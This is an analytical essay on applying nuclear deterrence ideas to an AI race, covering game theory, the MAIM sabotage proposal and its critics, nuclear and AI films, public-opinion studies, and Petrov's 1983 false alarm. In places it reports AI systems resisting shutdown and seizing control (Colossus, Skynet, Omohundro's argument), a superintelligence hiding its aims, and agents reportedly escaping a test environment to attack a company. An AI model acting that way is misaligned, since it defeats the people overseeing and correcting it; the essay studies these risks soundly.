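In the prisoner's dilemma, a game devised at RAND, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both sides therefore race, and each gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 if both had held back. The game models the distrust in an arms race, where each government expects the other to cheat.

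| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver should swerve if the other will drive on, and drive on if the other will swerve. Each therefore tries to convince the other that he will never swerve, and if both mean it, they crash. A nuclear crisis is similar, because both sides want to avoid war but each wants the other to back down.

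The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken differ only in which outcome is worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is holding back alone, while in Chicken it is the crash that happens when neither player holds back. An AI race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma if a country would lose more by letting its rival build superintelligence first, and Chicken if it would lose more by joining a race that ends with nobody in control.

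RAND's Thomas Schelling asked how a government could use nuclear weapons to win at Chicken. If both sides can retaliate, starting a nuclear war on purpose is suicidal, so the other side need not believe a threat to do it. His answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can make war slightly more likely, such as by sending ships into a confrontation where a captain might misread his orders, and leave the other side to end the danger by backing down. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where people may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which they choose to jump.

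Suppose that each side would lose 100 in a war and that the dispute is worth 5 to one of them. That side would never start the war deliberately, but it might accept a 3 per cent risk of war, which is an average loss of 3. An opponent to whom the dispute is worth only 2 should give way. The side that tolerates more risk usually wins, unless an accident starts the war first.

Andreas Kluth applied both games to AI in a September 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. He saw one Prisoner's Dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic and another between the United States and China. All of them would be safer if they slowed down together, as Anthropic's head had urged, but each had to assume the others might cheat. Kluth thought Chicken fitted even better, because the race was unstable and a crash could mean extinction. He compared the race to two enemies holding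 matches in a room full of gasoline, except that with AI the matches have begun to light themselves and build new matches.

Kluth also argued that rivals who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can reach stability, as the superpowers did. But repetition helps only if a cheat can expect punishment in a later round, and there will be no later round if the first superintelligence settles the contest for good. The game of Chicken is also an imperfect model, because it assumes both drivers know they will crash if neither swerves. Many people who build AI doubt that their race will end in catastrophe, so they don't have that reason to back down.

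Other writers think both games are too gloomy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who call the race a trust dilemma. If racing makes war and loss of control likely, each country does best when both hold back, and it would race only because it feared that the other was racing. Kluth ends with a similar game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can share a stag if they cooperate, but one who goes off alone gets only a rabbit. Each government in that position would need only good evidence that the other was holding back, because it would not be tempted to cheat.

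### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because they would feel threatened whether or not the rival could control the result. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals, and a state that lost control of it might destroy everyone.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed attacks on AI projects in 2023, when he called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with air strikes on data centres that broke it. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought states could threaten such attacks without first agreeing a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, and cites earlier sabotage of nuclear programmes, including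 Allied attacks on Germany's and American cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's.

Under MAIM, states would escalate in steps, so that a rival had several chances to back down:

- spying, to learn what the rival is building
- covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
- open cyberattacks on the project
- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

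Hendrycks later answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), an essay written with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. They argue that the most advanced AI is easy to sabotage because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

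For the standoff to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, to allow inspections, and to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians. The clearest trigger they name for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This is roughly what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

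### An example with numbers

Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses K if its rivals detect and stop it, compared with not trying at all. If the chance of being stopped is p, the attempt is worth (1 − p)G − pK on average. The threat deters the state only if that is negative, which means

p > G / (G + K).

With G = 10 and K = 5, deterrence works only if the chance of being stopped is above 67 per cent. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the project and an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging it once they detect it, their chance of stopping it is 56 per cent. Deterrence fails in this case because the attempt is still worth 1.6 on average.

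By the same rule, nuclear deterrence can work with a much lower chance of punishment. If an attacker hopes to gain 10 but would lose 1,000 in a retaliatory strike, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A state whose AI project is sabotaged loses only the project, so rivals have to be good at both finding and stopping such projects to deter it. The larger the prize, the better they have to be. If superintelligence is worth 100 and K is still 5, the chance of being stopped must exceed 95 per cent.

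RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it. In the formula, that makes K almost zero, so only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

One remedy is to raise K by threatening more than the project. In the example, raising it from 5 to 8 would be just enough. MIRI describes this as moving from deterrence by denial, where the threat is that the project will fail, to deterrence by punishment, where the state would suffer even if the project succeeded. Abecassis thought that MAIM would probably need such punishment, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

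Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They argued that a state that continues its project must spend money on protecting it, which leaves less for research, and that other states can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They have a point, since rivals in the example still stop the project 56 per cent of the time. But this claim is weaker than the original one, that no state would dare to try to build superintelligence. A world in which states keep trying and their rivals keep sabotaging them may be safer than an unchecked race, but it would hardly be stable.

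The size of the leader's gain, G, is also disputed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubted that the leader would gain total domination. They thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model and protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. If they are right, G is smaller and a threat deters the leader more easily, but rivals also have less reason to risk a war by making one.

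### Red lines and hidden projects

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and everyone knows that it would bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney saw no equivalent in AI, because a country can move a little closer to superintelligence each month without ever reaching a point that clearly justifies an attack. MIRI added that waiting until AI research is fully automated would leave rivals almost no time to respond. Abecassis also found the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

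Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders may not see it. By September 2026, Kluth was writing that AI agents had begun to build the next generation of models. If that is even partly true, companies have been moving gradually towards the proposed line, as Wildeford and Delaney expected.

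Spies might also watch the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that governments can count chips and data centres, but that these counts don't reveal better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built much more cheaply than comparable American ones. Arnold feared that a government might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Spies would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some of them at several sites.

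Sabotage might not work even against a project that rivals had found. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers whose training run is spoiled can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis had seen both sides use sabotage in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, where it slowed AI development but never stopped it. In an essay from early 2026, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argued that neither America nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

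A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepted that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make it less stable than MAD, but thought neither was a serious problem while there were few advanced data centres and security was so bad. The commenter suggested that states could threaten to attack anyone who began building a large data centre underground, since the construction would at least be visible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if AI projects became proof against hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten them only with missiles, so any threat would be one of war.

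### The pressure to strike early

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes the same danger between states. A government that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project may attack first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

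Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for this, not MAIM. They argue that governments that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider attacking it whether or not anyone has written a theory about it, and that inspections and agreed steps would make a mistaken attack less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that states would otherwise leave each other alone. But Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that governments will become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

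A government can answer a threat to sabotage its AI project with a threat of its own. Wildeford and Delaney noted that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This puts both governments back in a game of Chicken, where the threat of sabotage works only if it leaves something to chance.

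### Prevention instead of retaliation

Mazarr wrote that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Under MAD, peace came from each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM relies on first strikes or the threat of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want AI projects to stay easy to destroy, whereas Wohlstetter wanted weapons that could survive any enemy attack.

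*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the threat of retaliation cannot deter countries in an AI race the way it deters nuclear attack. If the leading country builds an AI it can control, the loser will be too weak to strike back. If the leader loses control of the AI, everyone suffers, including the country that might have retaliated.

Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that MAIM, unlike MAD, works by prevention. They compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, called the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", and thought it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD. This is logically reasonable, since a comparison can introduce an idea without proving it. But MAD is remembered for preventing nuclear war for decades, while attacks on nuclear programmes have a much more mixed record. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began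 a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. The name MAIM is likely to remind people of MAD, the more successful policy. MAIM's proponents used the nuclear parallel to present the idea and set it aside when critics tested it, which is some evidence that people make the comparison partly because it is useful.

The RAND critics have the stronger claim to be continuing Wohlstetter's work, because they defend the principle he set out when he was at RAND. Mazarr proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and protect, disperse and duplicate their computers so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War, and recommend making the American AI industry more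 resilient. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack meant to absorb it before responding.

The plan to protect computers from rivals depends on how quickly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and to be stronger in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If he is right, protecting computers makes everyone calmer. If one project suddenly pulls far ahead, the same protection would keep its rivals from stopping it, and nobody outside could intervene if its developers lost control.

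MIRI instead wanted a line much earlier than automated research, on making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to see than a model's abilities, so this would solve part of the detection problem, but it would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja moved some way towards this position in September 2025. They still named automated research as the main trigger, but accepted that states might need earlier lines with more room for error. They described MAIM as a way to gain some years until inspections could support something more stable.

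### The AI as a prize or a danger

People who discuss AI in terms of deterrence mostly talk about what the US and Chinese governments will do. They treat the companies that train AI systems as national assets and give less attention to how to make an AI do what its builders intend, the question that most AI safety researchers work on.

Hendrycks does consider that question. He presented the paper to LessWrong readers in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, with commentary on the parts he thought would interest them. He and Khoja also argue that a state that lets AI systems design their successors may lose control of the result, so even its allies should worry. But they treat loss of control mainly as another reason for one state to sabotage another.

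In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of an AI race between the superpowers: a country may lose the race, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Scholars of international relations know the first two from earlier arms races. They call an analysis that leaves out the third "drastically incomplete", because the superintelligence itself could end up ruling whichever country built it.

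Including that danger in the calculation can reverse the result. In the earlier example, success was worth 10. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a finished superintelligence escapes control, and that the state would then lose 100. The expected value of success is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or minus 12. A government that believed these numbers would not build the system even if nobody threatened it. Threats would matter only against governments that thought the danger was smaller or expected to manage it. Good evidence about the danger might restrain some of these governments more easily than sabotage could.

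Deterrence also works only on someone who fears the threat. Soviet and American leaders wanted their countries to survive, and each side could count on the other wanting this too. Kluth thinks the Cold War's games break down once AI models become players themselves, because an AI may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. A threat to destroy data centres might stop a government from building such a system, but once the system has escaped, its makers may have no way to threaten it.

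## Nuclear war in film, fiction and public warnings

A film in 1970 had already told the story of an AI that no threat could restrain, which Kluth feared in 2026. Writers began imagining nuclear war much earlier. H. G. Wells introduced atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), the novel Szilárd remembered when he thought of the chain reaction. Wells based them on radium, which releases its energy slowly, so his bombs keep erupting for years after airmen drop them by hand. They destroy most of the world's great cities, and the survivors set up a world government and use atomic energy to live in comfort. By coincidence, the scientist in the novel learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year of Szilárd's idea.

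Wells's novel has no thinking machines. Six years later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and kill nearly everyone without nuclear weapons. Few writers combined the two dangers until both the bomb and the computer existed.

### Old fears attached to the atom

The historian Spencer Weart, who reconstructed Szilárd's campaign for secrecy, argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that people applied images they already had to nuclear energy. Alchemists had tried to turn one element into another, and in legend they were punished for seeking forbidden knowledge. In 1901 Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy found that radioactive elements do change into others. Soddy called it transmutation, and Rutherford told him not to, in case people took them for alchemists. Three years later Soddy said in a lecture that whoever controlled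 atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. Popular writers took up the theme, and some, like Wells, expected a golden age to follow the destruction, as in religious accounts of the end of the world.

Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), studied editorials, sermons, cartoons, songs and polls from the first five years after Hiroshima. On the evening of 6 August 1945, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told Americans that they might have created a Frankenstein. In *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992), Boyer showed that many preachers read Bible verses as predictions of the bomb, including one about the elements melting "with fervent heat".

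Weart's best evidence is that people were writing about atomic doomsday forty years before anyone could build a bomb, so they can't have got the idea from Hiroshima. It is harder to show that these images made people more afraid once the bomb existed, because a weapon that destroys a city would frighten someone who had never heard of alchemy. People writing about machines could also draw on the same images, and *Frankenstein* is about an artificial being. Some of what writers on AI seem to have borrowed from the bomb may therefore come from older stories.

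After the war, atomic scientists deliberately frightened the public to win support for international control of the bomb. Boyer also thought the fear they stirred up later helped to win support for a bigger American arsenal.

### Machines that start nuclear wars

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the first film to combine AI with nuclear weapons was arguably *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which a supercomputer schemes to rule the world. Four later films did more to establish this kind of story, and the machine goes wrong for a different reason in each.

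In Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a mad American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine, a set of buried bombs that will make the surface of the earth uninhabitable if anyone attacks the country or tries to switch the machine off. The machine has no intelligence. The Soviets made it automatic so that nobody could doubt the threat, but their leader had not yet announced it. One bomber gets through, and the machine goes off as its builders intended. Kubrick took the idea from Herman Kahn, who had described such a device in *On Thermonuclear War* to show where relying on deterrence alone could lead. Kubrick also consulted Thomas Schelling.

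In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer sole control of its missiles because a computer can't panic or lose its temper. Engineers seal it inside a mountain so nobody can tamper with it. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The two machines later merge and take over the world. Colossus says that people built it to prevent war and that it has done so.

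*WarGames* (1983) begins with a test in which many American missile crews refuse to launch, so the Air Force replaces them with a computer. A teenager breaks into it while looking for games and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer does not distinguish the game from a real war. It keeps trying to win after he disconnects, and comes close to launching real missiles. He stops it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself. It learns that some games have no winner, tries every nuclear war it can simulate, and gives up. Wiener had described much the same danger in 1960, when he wrote about training a machine on war games. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, gave the screenwriters technical advice.

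James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains the cause of its war in only a few lines. The American military trusts a defence network, Skynet, to run everything, and Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), gives Skynet a clearer motive. Its operators try to shut it down, so it attacks Russia, knowing that the Russian response will kill its enemies at home.

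Colossus comes closest to what AI safety researchers fear. It has a badly chosen goal and a reason to stop anyone from interfering with it, but no hatred of people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off, because they can't achieve the goal if they are off. Skynet's behaviour in the sequel fits this argument too. But many AI safety researchers dislike the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 blog post that people treat *The Terminator* as though it were evidence, when a screenwriter made it up.

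The missiles are in these films probably more because the plot needed them than because of any theory about AI. A 1960s computer filled a room and couldn't move, so a writer who wanted it to threaten the world had to give it a weapon. The idea seemed plausible because the Air Force used a network of huge computers to watch for Soviet bombers.

### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, put the Doomsday Clock on its cover in June 1947. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the project's physicists, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. Two years later, after the first Soviet test, the editor moved them to three minutes, and the magazine has used the Clock to express its view of the danger ever since. The hands were furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes.

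Midnight on the Doomsday Clock originally represented nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* added climate change in 2007 and was discussing AI by the late 2010s. In January 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI Frontiers attributes the change to fear that governments will give AI a role in nuclear decisions, though that was only one of the *Bulletin*'s reasons.

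The Clock's setting is a judgement, and a second on it doesn't correspond to any measured amount of risk. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended before the editors could react, and they moved it back to twelve the following year. Taken literally, the Clock would mean that the world was in far more danger in January 2026 than during the Cuban crisis. It also combines war, climate change and AI into a single setting, as if they all led to the same catastrophe. The Swiss business school IMD copied the design in September 2024 for an AI Safety Clock, which it first set at 29 minutes to midnight.

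### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In the autumn of 1983 Americans heard two new warnings about nuclear war within weeks of each other. The first came from the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues, who had calculated what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the rain clouds that normally wash smoke out of the air. It could stay there for months, leaving the ground dark and cold. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons dropped on cities could cause severe cooling. Sagan described these results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, nearly two months before *Science* published them, and some scientists objected to that.

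Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model, found much milder cooling, and called the original prediction of apocalypse very unlikely. Climate scientists took up the question again from 2007 and found that the cooling might last for years. A 2022 study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause such cooling.

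The second warning was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. In the discussion that ABC broadcast afterwards, Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one holding nine thousand matches and the other seven thousand. Kluth applied Sagan's image to AI companies in 2026.

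William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University surveyed public opinion just before and just after the film's broadcast and found hardly any change. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after, and found that the film had more effect on how much people thought about nuclear war than on the policies they supported. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak objected that the pollsters had dismissed the film's impact too quickly, and reported some changes in what students believed and intended to do. The effects were probably small partly because opposition to nuclear weapons was already widespread. Close to a million people had marched against them in New York in June 1982, and most Americans already told pollsters that they wanted a freeze on nuclear arsenals.

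The film may still have mattered through its effect on Ronald Reagan, who watched it at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In Mechanic's *An interview with Annie Jacobsen* (2024), Jacobsen, who wrote *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, credits the film with a "Reagan Reversal". She says that he then called Mikhail Gorbachev, and that their talks led to the reduction of both arsenals.

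This can't be right as it stands, because Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985. In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that America needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He had said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan did adopt a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, but the political scientist Beth Fischer, whose 1997 book named this reversal, thinks Soviet alarm at a NATO exercise and a briefing on American war plans also influenced him. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has said that the story of Reagan sending him a telegram crediting the film is a myth. The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but only weakly supports the claim that it changed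 what he did.

*WarGames* has a better claim to have influenced policy, because it prompted a question that officials could investigate, and there is a record of them doing so. Reagan saw the film in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could break into the military's computers. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), the general came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

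Joe Biden had a similar experience with AI. He watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David a few months before he signed an executive order on AI. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the film had given the president plenty more to worry about. But officials had already been working on AI policy for months, so the film probably didn't prompt the order.

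### The search for an AI equivalent

Many campaigners on AI risk believe that films and symbols helped to end the nuclear arms race, and they would like similar ones about AI. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson cites *Dr. Strangelove* and the Doomsday Clock as examples of the culture that helped to bring about the test ban treaty of 1963 and the missile treaty of 1987. However, *Dr. Strangelove* came out in January 1964, so it could not have contributed to the test ban treaty.

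The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has made its own films. *Slaughterbots* (2017) shows swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, and *Artificial Escalation* (2023) shows the United States and China stumbling into nuclear war after they add AI to their command systems. The documentary *The AI Doc* reached American cinemas in 2026. The scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, both came out in 2025. None of these has had an audience as large as that of *The Day After*, which aired when Americans had only a few channels.

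Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, count *The Day After* as a success but doubt that a film about extinction by AI could repeat it. In 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Nobody has such memories of an AI takeover. This reasonably explains why nuclear war is easier to imagine, but it explains less about the film's success, since the film changed poll results so little.

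### What surveys and experiments have found

Many Americans agree with ranking AI alongside nuclear war when asked about the comparison. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, asked 2,407 American adults about the statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It estimated that 59 per cent of the population agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. But 68 per cent worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other priorities mattered more, often climate change, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

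When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name likely causes of human extinction, 42 per cent mentioned nuclear weapons but only 9 per cent mentioned AI. The share who think of AI is probably growing. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a campaigner reports that awareness of the danger rose from 7 per cent of Americans in December 2022 to 24 per cent in the latest of four surveys, though he calls the method rough.

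These polls can't measure whether the nuclear comparison persuades anyone. To find out, researchers would have to show half of a sample the statement with the words about nuclear war and the other half the statement without them. The available experiments test the broader question of whether talk of extinction changes people's minds.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, about 7 per cent of the scale's range,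 and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms such as bias and job losses. They found no consistent sign of this, and people remained more concerned about the present harms whatever they had read. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that newspapers, funders and regulators have limited attention, even if a reader's worries can grow without limit. It says that whether extinction stories distract these institutions from present harms is still an open question.

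Trippenbach and his co-authors tested which messages would move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages, drawn from a list of eighteen, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about AI and weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. The test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a missile heading for Chicago, so it can't have lifted the score for weapons. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last can still persuade people. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which was already arguing for everyday themes.

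More recent tests suggest that the order of the story matters. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had focus groups react to messages about AI (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Both conservatives and liberals responded well to an account that began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and only then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but this result is compatible with the other two. People may take an extinction warning more seriously once they have a nearer example in mind.

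Longer and more vivid material sometimes has larger effects, though the evidence is poor. Wilson reports that 52 per cent of the people in his pilot study became moderately or much more concerned after reading one article about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people before and after a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70 per cent, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical. The evidence about nuclear weapons is better. Koch and Wells found in 2021 that vivid information about the results of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022).

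Boyer found that fear does not always push people towards restraint. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal experiment in which people read a scenario where China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. They then put the chance of agreements on AI between the United States and China 5 to 9 percentage points higher, but 38 per cent also said they would authorise a military strike.

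### One sudden explosion

The argument for using nuclear imagery is that people can picture a mushroom cloud far more easily than an AI catastrophe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a comparison can be useful even when the likeness is weak. It gives people words for a new problem and makes radical proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. Trippenbach and his co-authors accept that *The Terminator* and similar films gave the public some way to imagine losing control of AI, though they think the killer robots also made that risk harder to take seriously.

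Film images of menacing machines may do less harm than critics assume. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an American experiment from 2021 in which such images did not change support for AI on their own, but the accompanying text did. People who read a text that compared AI to Pandora's box supported it less than people who read about social progress.

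A more serious objection is that comparing AI to a bomb leads people to expect a single moment of disaster that comes without earlier harm and can't be remedied. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how present-day AI could make other dangers to humanity worse without ever taking over. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Someone expecting a sudden disaster might not recognise either the worsening dangers or the accumulating harms.

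But some people expect a sudden end for reasons unrelated to films. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win, so people would get no useful warning and no second attempt. If they are right, the bomb is a good image for the danger. So whether the imagery misleads people depends on how fast AI will improve and how well it could hide its aims. AI researchers have not settled either question.

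AI Frontiers argues that, on nuclear war itself, the films have led researchers to study the wrong problem. A widely reported study at King's College London in early 2026 found that AI models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. But no leader is likely to let such a model decide whether to use them. There are no past nuclear wars to train it on, as Wiener recognised in 1960, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control. Soviet history mostly supports this. In the 1980s Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic retaliation system, much like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, but built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

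AI Frontiers describes a greater danger from missiles that use AI to steer around radar and defences. A president now has perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack, and these weapons could cut that to less than ten. People would still decide whether to start a war, but they would have less time to find out that a warning was false.

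## Stanislav Petrov and the holiday named after him

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack was false. He correctly decided that it was. Rationalists now celebrate the anniversary as Petrov Day, the closest thing people who worry about AI have to their own holiday.

### The night of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had recently begun to rely on Oko, a network of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Officers monitored it from Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow. Tensions were high that month after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, including an American congressman. *Petrov Day*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, says that Soviet strategy was "launch on warning", a counter-attack as soon as the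 satellites detected missiles.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night. Shortly after midnight the computers reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more. LessWrong's *Petrov Day* quotes an account in which red lights flashed and everyone jumped up and looked at him. The staff checked the system on 30 levels, and it gave its own warning the highest rating for reliability. The procedure, which Petrov had written himself, was to report an attack.

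Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would not come from just one base, and that a computer is "by definition, brainless". He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But in 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been completely sure, and he could only wait to see whether anything arrived.

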